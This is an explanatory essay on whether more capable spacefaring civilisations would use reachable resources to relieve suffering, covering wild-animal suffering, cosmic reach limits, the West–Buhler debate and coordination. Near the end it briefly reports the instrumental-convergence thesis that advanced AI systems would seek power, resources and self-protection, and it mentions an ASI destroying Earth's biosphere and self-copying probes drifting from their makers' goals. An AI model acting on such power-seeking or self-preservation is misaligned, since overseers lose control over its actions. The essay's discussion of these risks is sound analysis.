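# Whether more capable civilisations would use reachable resources to reduce suffering

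## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Life on Earth involves a great deal of suffering, much of it in wild animals that live briefly and die painfully, and similar life may exist on other planets. A civilisation able to travel between stars could relieve that suffering, add to it or ignore it. People who think about the long-term future disagree about whether such civilisations would tend to relieve it. The question involves ethics, cosmology and the study of future technology.

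Suppose a civilisation's ships reach a planet where animals have evolved by natural selection. In one species, 999 of every 1,000 hatchlings die of exposure or predation, the figure *Kardashev for Kindness* gives for sea turtles on Earth. The visitors could help these animals, use the planet for something else, such as mining, or leave it alone, in which case the hatchlings would go on dying. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects environmentalists to argue for leaving alien habitats as they are, and expects others to refuse to spend the energy on a rescue unless they also planned to mine the planet. The philosopher David Pearce (2025), in *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, distinguishes between retiring such an ecosystem, which means bringing its animal life to an end, and reprogramming it, which means redesigning the animals so that they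 no longer suffer. He calls retirement politically unacceptable.

The question of whether greater capability makes a civilisation more likely to help reduce suffering can be read in two ways. On the growth reading, the question is whether a single civilisation does more to reduce suffering as it becomes more capable. On the comparison reading, it is whether more capable civilisations do more to reduce suffering than less capable ones.

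The growth and comparison readings can give different answers. In an invented example, civilisation A grows from 1 unit of resources to 10, and the share it spends on relieving suffering rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Civilisation B grows from 1 unit to 1,000, and its share rises from zero to 0.1 per cent. Both help more as they grow, so the answer on the growth reading is yes. But B ends up spending 1 unit on relief while A spends 2, even though B has a hundred times A's resources, so the answer on the comparison reading is no. If B became so large because it spent almost nothing on anything except expansion, then its low spending on relief helps explain its size.

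An early version of the comparison reading appears in an objection that Pearce prints on his website, HedWeb, with thanks to Tom Murcko. The objection is that if the universe contains millions of intelligent species, some are almost certainly more advanced than humans, and some of those have other goals. The final outcome will then be whatever the most advanced species wants, and human work against suffering will stay local and temporary. Pearce replies that nobody has found any sign of another technological civilisation, and he tentatively concludes that none exists within a few billion light years. If he is right, there is no nearby civilisation to compare with humanity, so the growth reading, applied to humanity and its descendants, is the one that matters. Otherwise, other civilisations may take the same galaxies whether or not humans do, so *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring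 Civilizations* compares civilisations by the value they produce per unit of resources.

### Capability, control, concern and alignment

A civilisation's capability is what it could bring about with its knowledge, technology and energy, regardless of its goals. Its reachable resources are the matter and energy it could ever get to. These are limited because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so nothing that leaves Earth today can reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so the affectable part is (16.5/46.4)³ of its volume, or about 4.5 per cent, and it shrinks every year. Ord's figures depend on the standard cosmological model,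 which he notes is not settled science.

Control is the degree to which someone's aims, rather than competition, drift or accident, explain what happens to resources. A civilisation can reach resources without controlling them. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), if a civilisation expands at about 26 per cent of the speed of light, settlers in half of the volume it finally occupies will never be able to signal the home galaxy, because the universe keeps expanding during their outward journey. If v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the share of the volume that can still signal home is 1/(1+v)³, which falls to one eighth as v approaches 1. A government at home could send instructions to the outer regions but could never learn whether anyone there had followed them.

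Concern for suffering is the weight an agent gives to preventing suffering, including that of beings with no power over the agent. It is distinct from capability, though we tend to use "advanced" for both when describing a society. The astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by energy use, and his Type III controls the energy of a whole galaxy. *Kardashev for Kindness* proposes a rival ranking whose Type III is a civilisation in which nothing and no one has to suffer. A civilisation could rank highest on Kardashev's scale and lowest on the other. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same distinction in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, where they consider future agents' tools and preferences separately.

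Alignment is the match between the aims that determine how resources are used and some stated standard, such as a society's considered values. The term is most common in artificial intelligence research, where its meaning is narrower and varies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the term has many definitions, some incompatible, and that researchers in practice mostly work on making AI behave as intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows those intentions to be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A claim that a system is aligned therefore conveys little unless the speaker names the standard.

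The planet of the turtles shows how these ideas differ. A civilisation has the capability to help if its ships could reach the planet and redesign the ecology, even if no ship ever leaves. The planet is a reachable resource if a ship leaving now could ever arrive. If ten companies race to strip it, each afraid of the other nine, and leave a ruin that none of them wanted, there is plenty of capability but little control. If instead one government decides to keep the planet as a wilderness and sends machines that guard it as intended, there is control and the machines are aligned with their makers' intentions, but the hatchlings die as before. Concern for suffering is present only when someone with a say over the planet treats the animals' pain as a reason to act.

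### How moral views weigh the outcomes

On a symmetric view, happiness and suffering of equal intensity matter equally and can offset each other. Classical utilitarianism is the standard example. Sotala and Gloor (2017) illustrate this view in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, where a scenario with 10²⁰ happy lives may count as exactly as good as one with 10²⁰ miserable lives is bad. Someone who holds this view might accept enormous suffering to bring about even more happiness.

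Suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering, or extreme suffering, matters more than creating happiness, but they differ in how much more. Some permit an increase in suffering if it brings a much larger amount of good. Others give the worst suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of happiness could outweigh it. Some people hold such views because they think that never coming into existence harms nobody, whereas existing in agony plainly harms the person who suffers. Others are convinced that nothing can counterbalance torture.

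An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly greater than any that has existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause. Agents might cause the suffering on purpose or as a side effect of some large project, or it might arise in nature without anybody's involvement. If there were enough planets like the turtles' planet, their suffering would be a natural s-risk, and a civilisation that left them all alone would be allowing it to happen. The Center considers alignment, in the sense of making AI systems follow human intent, neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

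Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral concern today. It combines a moral claim, that future beings matter and probably make up the great majority of all beings, with a practical claim, that people now can predictably do them some good. The practical claim is easier to doubt, because small causes may have large effects, good or bad, over millions of years.

Arguments of this kind usually use expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that settling space has a 90 per cent chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 10 per cent chance of causing 200. Settling space would probably reduce suffering, but its expected effect is an increase of 11 units, because the expected harm is 0.1 × 200 = 20 units and the expected benefit is only 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is why unlikely catastrophes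 get so much attention in the literature.

### What has to be true for suffering to fall

For a civilisation to reduce suffering deliberately, and on balance, five things have to hold together:

1. Suffering lies within its reach. Nobody has yet found life beyond Earth, and Tomasik thinks that most of what exists is probably on the level of bacteria or plants.
2. The civilisation can find the suffering and prevent it. Pearce concedes on HedWeb that present technology could not detect suffering creatures on distant worlds. His 2025 talk adds a harder puzzle. He thinks that only AI could make the journey, and also that digital computers feel nothing, so he has to ask how an unfeeling machine would tell a creature that suffers from one that does not.
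3. Someone steers the resources.
4. The aims that steer them include that suffering. A civilisation might care deeply about its own members and have no view at all about hatchlings.
5. The relief exceeds the new suffering that the civilisation causes. Living things on a planet capture a tiny fraction of their star's energy, as Tomasik points out. A civilisation that captured much more could run far more minds than the planet ever held, and some of them might suffer.

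Greater capability clearly helps with reach and detection. Its effect on steering and aims is open to dispute. It also gives a civilisation more ways to cause or avoid new suffering.

The five conditions are less likely to hold together than any one of them is to hold alone. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At even odds for each, it is about 3 per cent. I would not rely heavily on such products, though, because the conditions are not independent. A civilisation that cares about alien animals will build instruments to look for them, so meeting the condition on aims makes detection more likely. Failure to meet a condition also need not lead to harm, since a civilisation that finds nobody to rescue and creates no suffering of its own leaves things as they were.

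A civilisation could also bypass the chain and end suffering without any concern for it, for example by dismantling the turtles' planet for building material. Tomasik considers an AI that does this everywhere it goes in pursuit of some pointless goal. He says it might reduce suffering by wiping out wild animals across the galaxy, but it would also have uses for workers, scientists and experiments, and these might involve sentient beings. The last condition, the balance of relief against new suffering, therefore applies to accidental relief too.

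### A smaller share can be a larger total

Suffering can increase even while things get better on average, and much optimism about the future rests on the average. Suppose that a civilisation has 10 billion members, of whom 20 per cent, or 2 billion, suffer severely. It spreads to other stars, grows to 1 trillion members, and cuts the proportion to 1 per cent. The proportion has fallen by a factor of twenty, but the number of sufferers has risen from 2 billion to 10 billion.

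The total number of sufferers is the share who suffer multiplied by the population, so if the population grows a hundredfold, the total falls only if the share falls by more than a factor of a hundred. Populations in space could grow by far more than that. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, which presumably requires digital minds, meaning possible sentient beings that run on computers. If one in a billion of those minds suffered, one star would have 10¹⁶ sufferers, more than a million times the present human population.

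The net effect of expansion also depends on how many sufferers the civilisation rescues. In the example, expansion added 8 billion sufferers. If the civilisation also relieved 3 billion suffering animals on other planets, the universe would still contain 5 billion more sufferers than if the civilisation had stayed at home. It would have to rescue more than 8 billion for expansion to reduce the total.

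Whether the expansion was a mistake depends on the moral view. On a symmetric view it may well have been a great improvement, since 990 billion members now live without severe suffering where 8 billion did before. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that a strongly suffering-focused view may reach the opposite verdict even when the ratio of good to bad is much better than today's. (Their term is "disvalue-focused", which also covers bad things other than suffering.)

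### Where the debate came from

Pearce wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), a manifesto for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, and Tomasik credits him with the phrase "cosmic rescue missions". The idea on HedWeb is to use self-reproducing robot probes, which others had proposed for exploring or colonising the galaxy, to relieve suffering. Pearce thought utilitarianism required such missions wherever they were feasible, but he acknowledged that covering one galaxy might take tens of millions of years and would need more political cohesion than any human society has shown. By 2025 he had dropped the idea of human crews as unrealistic.

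In an essay first written in December 2011 and revised until 2019, Tomasik argued that a civilisation able to relieve suffering in space could also spread it. Ships that can carry relief can also carry wildlife to barren planets, and a spacefaring society's computers can run simulations full of creatures in pain. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. He advised people worried about suffering to bargain with the settlers rather than fight them, accepting expansion in return for safeguards.

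If Tomasik was right about the balance, it was no longer obvious that helping humanity survive was good. A dispute over this followed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz defended efforts to prevent extinction as positive in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, partly because future people might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) holds that we may not know whether the long-term future is good on balance, and that a strong form of this ignorance would make reducing existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities. The dispute is unresolved, but priorities have changed. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) describes a significant shift over the last few years towards risks from AI that stop short of extinction, and says she has seen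 little discussion of the reasons for this shift that refers to the very long run.

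## What a civilisation could do about suffering, and whether falling costs are enough

Better technology plainly helps with the first two of the five conditions for reducing suffering, which are reaching the suffering and being able to find and prevent it. Some writers also think that better technology by itself does most of what is needed to meet the other three, because kindness will require so little sacrifice that fairly indifferent people will choose it.

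### How far a civilisation could travel

Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, measured on a map of where the galaxies are now. The expansion of space sets this limit. Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but the gaps between groups are growing, and under the standard model of cosmology they will eventually double every 12 billion years. Each billion years of travel therefore covers less distance on the map than the one before, even for light, and the total never exceeds 16.5 billion light years.

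A ship that keeps up a fraction F of the speed of light can reach a fraction F of the distance light can reach, and so F³ of the volume. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could reach a thousandth of the volume, or some 20 million galaxies. It would have to accelerate repeatedly to keep up its speed, because the expansion of the universe slows anything that coasts. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation already spread among the stars could relatively easily launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. About six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They count 4.13 billion such galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light and only 116 million at 50 per cent. The number falls more steeply than F³, as expected for probes that coast most of the way.

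Very fast probes may not be very useful. According to *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026), pulsars, the spinning remnants of dead stars, could accelerate tiny, electrically charged probes almost to the speed of light. Earlier work had assumed 1 per cent of that speed. But a probe 10 nanometres across could presumably do only simple tasks, and it would have to build much larger machines at its destination before it could help animals.

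The reachable region loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain reachable. Ord infers that a civilisation could reasonably wait a very long time if waiting improved its ships or plans even slightly. This holds if the aim is settlement, since an empty galaxy will still be there in a million years, but a civilisation that wants to reduce suffering has more reason to hurry because it can't help animals that live and die before it arrives.

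Distance causes the same kind of loss. Even at the speed of light, ships would take 30 billion years to get to the nearer half of the reachable galaxies, more than twice the present age of the universe. Animals have existed on Earth for less than a billion years. Most creatures now alive in distant galaxies will have died long before anyone from Earth could arrive, and their species will probably be extinct. The figure of 20 billion galaxies is a fair measure of the resources a civilisation might get, but it greatly overstates how much of today's suffering it could relieve.

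All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density, but it may be changing. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, or DESI, is mapping tens of millions of galaxies, and *ΛCDM* (2025) puts the evidence for changing dark energy at 3 to 4 sigma when researchers combine DESI's map with data on supernovae (exploding stars) and the afterglow of the Big Bang. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a catalogue of supernovae also suggests a change. But Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the cosmologist George Efstathiou, who notes that the DESI team puts the odds that its result is a fluke at 1 in 50,000 and says he is even more confident that the team has misinterpreted it.

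If dark energy weakens but the expansion keeps accelerating, a civilisation could still reach only a finite number of galaxies. If the acceleration stops permanently, Ord's limit no longer applies, and a patient civilisation could keep spreading until it met others. There is a remote possibility that the universe would then collapse.

### Telling which creatures suffer

Telescopes could not show a civilisation which distant planets need help, so it would have to go there or send probes. Light from a galaxy a billion light years away shows it roughly as it was a billion years ago, so an astronomer there who looked at Earth now would see a planet of microbes.

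Sending a probe to look for suffering would be hard even in the nearest star system. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) considers a probe that travels the 4.24 light years there at a fifth of the speed of light. Dust would hit a spacecraft one centimetre wide with about 5,600 joules of energy, roughly that of one or two rifle bullets, and the shielding would weigh at least ten grams. Cosmic rays would damage the electronics, and the paper calls sending the data home by light equally prohibitive. A far more capable civilisation could no doubt overcome these obstacles, but its pictures of forests and herds would not show what the animals feel.

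A probe that was unsure could ask its makers, but only if it was near enough to get an answer. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* considers colonies that can both signal home and receive a reply, and a simple calculation shows how few they are. Light that leaves now can only ever cover a limited comoving distance (distance with the expansion of the universe factored out). In the time a ship travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light takes to reach a colony at distance d, light would cover d/v. The question and the answer each cover another d. The total, d/v + 2d, must stay within the limit, so the colonies that can get an answer occupy 1/(1+2v)³ of the volume the ships finally reach. That is one eighth at half the speed of light, and about 4 per cent (1/27) close to the speed of light.

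Almost everywhere, then, the probe would have to carry its own test for which creatures suffer. People infer pain in other animals on Earth partly from nerves and behaviour like their own, which works because all these animals share ancestors with us. Alien animals would not. Too narrow a test would leave some creatures suffering, while too broad a test might lead the probe to spend its time redesigning creatures that feel nothing.

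### Means of relief

Pearce proposes reprogramming animals so that they feel what he calls gradients of bliss instead of pain. An injured animal would feel less pleasure, and the drop would still make it pull away. Rescuers might spread this change through a wild population with gene drives, genetic constructs that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit instead of the usual half.

Natural selection could undo this work. If a drop in pleasure protects an animal slightly less well than pain does, any mutant that regains pain will leave more young, and pain will return. The rescuers would probably have to leave machines behind to maintain the new genes for as long as the species lasted.

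Fertility control would reduce the number of animals born to die early. Suppose a female turtle lays 2,000 eggs in her life and two of the young survive to breed, which keeps the population steady. If rescuers cut the number of eggs to four and protected the young so that half survived, the adult population would stay the same and early deaths would fall from 1,998 to two. But the predators that used to eat the hatchlings would then starve unless the rescuers fed them or controlled their numbers too, so helping one species would soon involve managing an ecosystem.

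Some people would prefer to copy wild animals into simulated worlds where the software limits how much pain they can feel. Copying an animal doesn't help the original, though, so this relieves suffering only if someone also ends life in the physical ecosystem.

A civilisation could end that life just by using the planet or its star for something else. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) describes an artificial superintelligence that destroys Earth's biosphere while harvesting the Sun's energy. Even if a planet weren't worth mining, enough solar collectors around its star would leave it dark, and the animals would die of cold and hunger. That would be terrible, but it would happen once, whereas the hatchlings on the turtles' planet die in every generation.

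Whether such an ending counts as relief depends on how bad the animals' lives are. On a symmetric view, the loss of future generations is a gain if most of those lives contain more suffering than happiness, and otherwise a harm, even though suffering has fallen. People who have thought about wild animals disagree about how bad their lives are. A civilisation that wanted only energy would not need to settle this question, and it would stop wherever the energy was no longer worth collecting.

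### West's argument from laziness

West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, makes a much more hopeful case for capability. Ben West had expected the future to be bad, mainly because of factory farming. Chickens once had to go outdoors, since without sunlight they developed vitamin D deficiency. When chemists learned to make vitamins, farmers could keep the birds indoors for life, and antibiotics let them pack the birds more closely. Technology appeared to be making things worse. Over lunch in late 2014 an acquaintance, whom West does not name, persuaded him otherwise with an argument that runs as follows:

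1. People are mostly lazy, not evil.
2. So suffering will persist only where it saves people effort.
3. The most efficient ways of doing things do not seem to require suffering.
4. So technological progress will lead people to methods without suffering.
5. People will also go to a little trouble to reduce suffering.
6. Progress reduces the amount of trouble this takes.
7. So the future will contain less net suffering.
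8. So the future will be good.

The argument has two strands. In the efficiency strand (steps 1 to 4), people abandon cruel methods because better ones happen not to be cruel. Nobody has to care about the victims, so if this strand holds, capability alone is enough. In the effort strand (steps 5 and 6), people care a little, and progress reduces the effort needed to act on that concern to a level they will accept.

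Readers objected to several steps when West published the argument. One doubted that people are merely lazy, citing torture for religious reasons, and West answered that a desire for power explains such cases better than a wish for suffering itself. Another reader pointed out that farmers worked hard to rebuild their chicken houses so that each bird had less space, which looks more like greed than laziness. But the part of the argument about efficiency applies equally well to greedy people, who will also drop a cruel method when a cheaper one appears.

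The last step is the weakest. A method that avoids suffering by avoiding consciousness also prevents happiness, so a future could have little suffering but also little of value. West had assumed that if things keep improving they must eventually become good, but he acknowledged in the discussion that they might level off while still bad.

### Draught animals, slavery and cultivated meat

West's examples are horses and mules, slavery, and meat grown from cells. They support the two strands to different degrees.

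Horses and mules best fit the argument that efficiency reduces suffering. People replaced them with cars and trucks because the vehicles did the work better, and no appeal to kindness was needed. But engines replaced only muscle, so they could not substitute for animals kept for meat, milk or eggs. People also did not generally set the working animals free. They bred fewer of them, so the gain came mostly from fewer animals being born into hard lives.

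West suggests that the United States outlawed slavery because industrialisation had made slave labour unnecessary for creating wealth in much of the country. One reply to him mainly credits changing moral views. The law itself is some evidence for the reply, since nobody needs to ban a practice that is no longer profitable. Technology also encouraged slavery for a time, when the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, made slave-grown cotton far more profitable. Another reader compared about 30 million slaves in the world today with 3 million in the United States at the peak, but admitted that this does not show the worldwide trend. Abolition looks like a case for the effort strand, in which industry lowered the cost of a reform that some people already wanted on moral grounds.

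West also notes that some shoppers pay extra for chocolate made without slavery, while no comparable group pays extra for chocolate made with it. He expects slavery in the industry to die out once machines are nearly as good as humans at growing cocoa.

West presumes that growing meat without an animal will become the more efficient method, because the animal's conscious experience contributes nothing to the product. He allows that opponents of genetic modification might turn against it. Factory production also may not always be more efficient than using an animal. Researchers have bred hens that lay eggs containing anti-cancer drugs, because a living bird can be a cheap way to make a complicated molecule. A reader of West's essay also traces cultivated meat to people who were worried about farmed animals. If that is right, concern for animals helped produce the technology that is supposed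 to make such concern unnecessary.

West gives no figures for any of these cases, and he chose them because they fit his argument. They show that progress can make cruelty obsolete, but not how often it does, and in his own story about vitamin D, progress had the opposite effect.

### Buhler's reply

In *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering* (2023), Jim Buhler grants that efficient methods have tended to involve less suffering so far, but argues that this was luck. Machines replaced slaves and mules because human and animal bodies tire, need food and have limited strength. Even if the slaves and mules had felt nothing, machines would still have done the job better and replaced them.

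If efficient methods tended to be the painless ones in the past because bodies were limited, that pattern should end when those limits do. Future beings that suffer might be digital, or might have bodies engineered to work much harder than a mule can. There would then be no general reason for the efficient method to be the painless one.

One of Buhler's readers, Vasco Grilo, objected that severe suffering does limit output, because animals in bad enough conditions fall ill and die. Buhler answered that the limit comes from the animals' physical needs, and that suffering is only a sign that those needs are not being met. Grilo agreed. The vitamin D story supports Buhler. While hens needed sunlight to stay healthy, farmers let them spend some time outdoors out of self-interest. Once a supplement met that need, farmers kept the hens indoors, and farms became more efficient.

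West replied with an example from computing. He called quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, provably the most efficient. (More exactly, no method that works by comparing items can do much better on average.) He was fairly confident that quicksort involves no suffering, and that a program which suffered while sorting would be slower. In that case, the more efficient program is the one without suffering, for reasons unrelated to having a body. West did not know whether this extends to more complex programs, but said he would be surprised if Buhler were more than 90 per cent confident that it does not.

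Buhler was sympathetic and thought the example might well generalise, but only to suffering that serves to motivate a program. People may sometimes want the suffering itself, or a mind capable of it, as in an experiment on sentient subjects, and a faster algorithm would not replace that. (The section on expansion also covers the practical uses that people might find for suffering digital minds.) West found some such cases plausible. He had written in 2017 that his third step becomes weaker the more uses suffering has, and in 2023 he said he had changed his mind most on this point. He still did not consider the argument debunked, because a few useful forms of suffering would not make the future bad overall. Buhler agreed that they would not, and said he had never claimed otherwise.

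By the end, the disagreement was narrow. Buhler had shown that the historical cases give little support to a forecast about beings without animal bodies. West had a separate reason for optimism, but it covers only tasks where nobody has a use for a feeling mind, of which sorting a list is about the clearest example. We don't know what happens with programs that learn and plan. One reader suggested that suffering may be closely linked to learning. West said he would find that surprising, but granted that it would weaken his case.

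The efficiency strand covers only the methods people use to get what they want, a gap that neither of them discusses. Nobody uses the hatchlings on the turtles' planet for anything, so there is no harmful method for a better one to replace. Any deliberate help from technology would have to come through the effort strand.

### Why cheaper kindness does not go far

Buhler tentatively accepts the effort strand as sound but "pretty weak on its own". He does not say why, but a simple model can explain it. Let c be the cost of preventing some piece of suffering, and let w be the most an agent would pay to prevent it. The agent acts when w is greater than c. Better technology lowers c, so an agent with even a slight concern for suffering will act once c has fallen far enough. An agent with no concern has a w of zero and will not act at any positive cost. An agent that wants nature left alone may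 have a negative w, and would refuse to intervene even if doing so cost nothing.

So falling costs can make up for weak concern but not for its absence. As evidence that ordinary people have a positive w, West cites the fact that some of them pay more for products they believe are less cruel, while no large group pays more for extra cruelty. But this evidence comes from people buying food, so it provides little evidence about whether they would pay to help animals that nobody uses. One of his readers expected progress against suffering that humans plainly cause, such as that of farmed animals, but much less against suffering that humans don't cause.

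Progress does not always lower c either. c includes whatever the agent gives up by not doing the crueller thing, and new technology can increase that as easily as it reduces the work involved. Before synthetic vitamin D, hens kept indoors fell ill, so letting them outside cost the farmer nothing extra. Once the vitamin kept indoor hens healthy, letting them outside meant giving up the money that indoor housing saved.

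The total cost also depends on how many animals are within reach. If the cost of helping one animal falls by a factor of a thousand while the number within reach rises by a factor of a million, helping all of them costs a thousand times as much as before. A civilisation whose wealth had grown a millionfold could easily pay, but a slight willingness to pay may not grow with wealth. For example, someone who gives the same small sum to charity every year gives a smaller share of their income after each pay rise.

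### Would a civilisation recreate wild nature?

Michael Dickens, who writes about animal welfare and AI, has set out an argument that does not depend on concern for animals at all. It is about scarcity. Imagine an artificial superintelligence, or ASI, that serves human welfare faithfully and is indifferent to animals. One might fear that it would fill the galaxies with wildlife because people like nature. Dickens thinks that people would want the resources for other things. The argument relies on these premises:

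1. Wild animals account for most of the suffering in the world today, and this is bad.
2. The far future matters most.
3. Suffering does not matter overwhelmingly more than happiness.
4. The reachable universe is finite, so whatever goes to wild nature is lost to other uses.
5. When people have to choose, they usually prefer the other uses, as the shrinking of untouched land over the past two centuries shows.
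6. A universe designed for happiness would contain more happiness than a wild one would contain suffering, because nobody designs nature to produce as much suffering as possible.

He does not claim that the argument is decisive. People with strongly suffering-focused views reject the third premise, which considerably limits who the argument applies to. For everyone else, the conclusion is about the balance of good and bad, and it could hold even if wild-animal suffering grew.

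People who value wilderness, for example, might spread it to other planets. The Milky Way may have about 300 million habitable planets. If a civilisation stocked one in a thousand of them with wildlife, it would use a negligible share of its resources, and there would be 300,000 living planets where there had been one. Dickens's fifth premise also rests on choices that people made when they were short of food and land. People whose other wants are satisfied can set aside resources for wilderness. Whether a civilisation with billions of galaxies would ever feel short of resources depends on whether its wants have a limit, which we can't infer from the clearing of Earth's forests.

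Wild nature can also take very few resources to create, because it reproduces itself. A group that valued life for its own sake could send microbes to barren planets in small spacecraft and let ecosystems evolve over billions of years. Competition would stop them on any planet that somebody else wanted, but on the others, stopping them would take more resources than letting them go ahead.

Simulations of nature are a better case for Dickens in one respect, because simulating an entire ecosystem in detail takes a great deal of computing that most users would not want to pay for. A game needs only the animals that the player can see, and it can leave out the parasites. A biologist studying evolution might need the detail. Wei Dai, replying to West, worried that people who want to live in a realistic historical or fantasy world may choose the lazy solution of filling it with conscious characters.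 With enough computing power, even a very small fraction of people doing this could cause an astronomical amount of suffering. Scarce computing keeps that fraction small, but each simulation becomes cheaper as capability grows.

The sixth premise can also support a much more pessimistic conclusion. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* starts from the same observation, that suffering in nature is incidental, and concludes that a future where someone deliberately tortured many humans would contain more suffering than one full of rainforests. If optimising a universe for happiness would produce more happiness than nature does, optimising one for cruelty would likewise produce more suffering. Dickens grants that his argument does not rule out risks of astronomical suffering.

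In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, Dickens (2026) gives a 30 per cent chance that humanity has time to solve alignment thoroughly and a 15 per cent chance that something like today's techniques succeeds. He puts the chance of a good result for animals at 80 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. If one of the two happens, the probability of a good result for animals is therefore (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / 0.45, or 70 per cent. He expects cheap synthetic meat to settle the conflict between animals and the people who eat them. He thinks the conflict between the suffering of wild animals and people's wish for nature to exist is harder to settle.

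It is harder partly because the scarcity argument concerns suffering that a civilisation might create, and applies much less to existing suffering. Recreating the turtles' planet elsewhere would use up resources, and a civilisation might choose not to do it for that reason. Leaving the original planet alone uses up nothing, unless somebody has another use for it. If the planet or its star is worth taking, the animals die and their suffering ends. If the planet is too poor in resources or too remote, a civilisation that does not care about the hatchlings has no reason to send a ship, however cheap ships have become.

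## Whether capability brings deliberate control over resources

Having powerful tools, gaining resources and directing those resources towards an aim are separate achievements, so a society advanced enough to settle galaxies may still be unable to decide collectively what it does. It might have ships that can reach the turtles' planet, and members who would like to help the hatchlings, and still send no help because nobody can decide what the ships do.

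Better technology often brings more resources. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a country or company that uses a temporary lead in technology to take the resources of the solar system. It might gain a billion times the energy that Earth receives from sunlight, enough to outgrow and dominate its rivals without fighting them. But the winner may not control how that energy is used. If companies and ministries inside a winning country compete as fiercely as the countries did, the energy may go to uses that none of them wanted.

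In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so does competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections. This suggests a rough test for control, which is whether things would have turned out differently if the people in charge had wanted something different.

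### Rival states, indifferent rulers and runaway probes

A civilisation might consist of fifty rich states, each with its own fleet. Every government would like to spend a tenth of its energy on relieving suffering, but none does, because it would have less left for defence and it fears its neighbours. If one government came to care much more about animals and launched a rescue anyway, its state would weaken and the other forty-nine would carry on as before. Each state may firmly control its own territory, but the civilisation has very little control over its resources as a whole.

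The same technology could instead belong to one world government whose officials and machines do as the rulers wish. Suppose the rulers want observatories and have no view about hatchlings. Their control is strong, because they would succeed if they wanted to save the hatchlings, but it doesn't help the animals. An advocate for the animals would at least know whom to persuade, whereas among the fifty states, winning over one government would achieve little.

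Probes that copy themselves are a less obvious case. Suppose a civilisation sends them out with orders to relieve suffering, and after a million years most are beyond contact. A probe that still follows its orders is doing what its makers wanted, but control fails if the orders change. If each act of copying has a one-in-a-million chance of altering a probe's goal, then after 1,000 generations about 0.1 per cent of the probes will have an altered goal somewhere in their ancestry. Any that copied themselves faster than the originals would take a growing share of the material. The fleet would then control more and more resources, but its makers' aims would explain less and less of what it did. Good error-checking could make such faults far rarer, but the makers would have to build it in before launch.

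### The case that capability and control go together

Almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to want resources. Someone who wants to cover planets with statues needs energy and materials, and so does someone who wants to rescue hatchlings. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and *The Selfish Machine* attributes it to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, among others. They expect advanced AI systems to seek power and resources and to protect themselves because doing so helps with so many different goals, even though natural selection never shaped these systems.

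If that is right, resources will tend to end up with agents that have aims and pursue them competently. But the argument applies to each agent separately. Fifty states with different goals all have the same reason to seize the next star before another state does, so instrumental convergence also gives them a motive for a race that leaves nobody in charge. It can also delay the use of resources. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, quotes Paul Christiano, who argues that a person who wanted to fill the universe with happy people would gather resources first, rather than start making people happy while rivals expanded unchecked. A rescuer who reasoned this way might spend millions of years acquiring galaxies before helping any animals.

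Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a civilisation that survives long enough to colonise space is probably "quite coordinated", because avoiding many of the risks of extinction takes coordination. They add that parties can cooperate without caring about each other, since war is expensive and both sides gain from a deal.

Survival is strong evidence that a civilisation is coordinated only if coordination makes survival much more likely. Suppose that 80 of 100 coordinated civilisations survive, but only 20 of 100 uncoordinated ones. Then 80 per cent of the survivors are coordinated. If 70 of the uncoordinated ones survive instead, the share falls to 53 per cent, slightly above the 50 per cent we started with.

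The inference can reverse for a civilisation that survives only because somebody worked to save it. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, crediting Trammell, that a world that needs saving is more likely to be uncoordinated or badly directed. In the example with 80 and 20 survivors, 20 coordinated and 80 uncoordinated civilisations are heading for extinction. If work on extinction risk rescues a tenth of each, it saves 2 coordinated and 8 uncoordinated ones.

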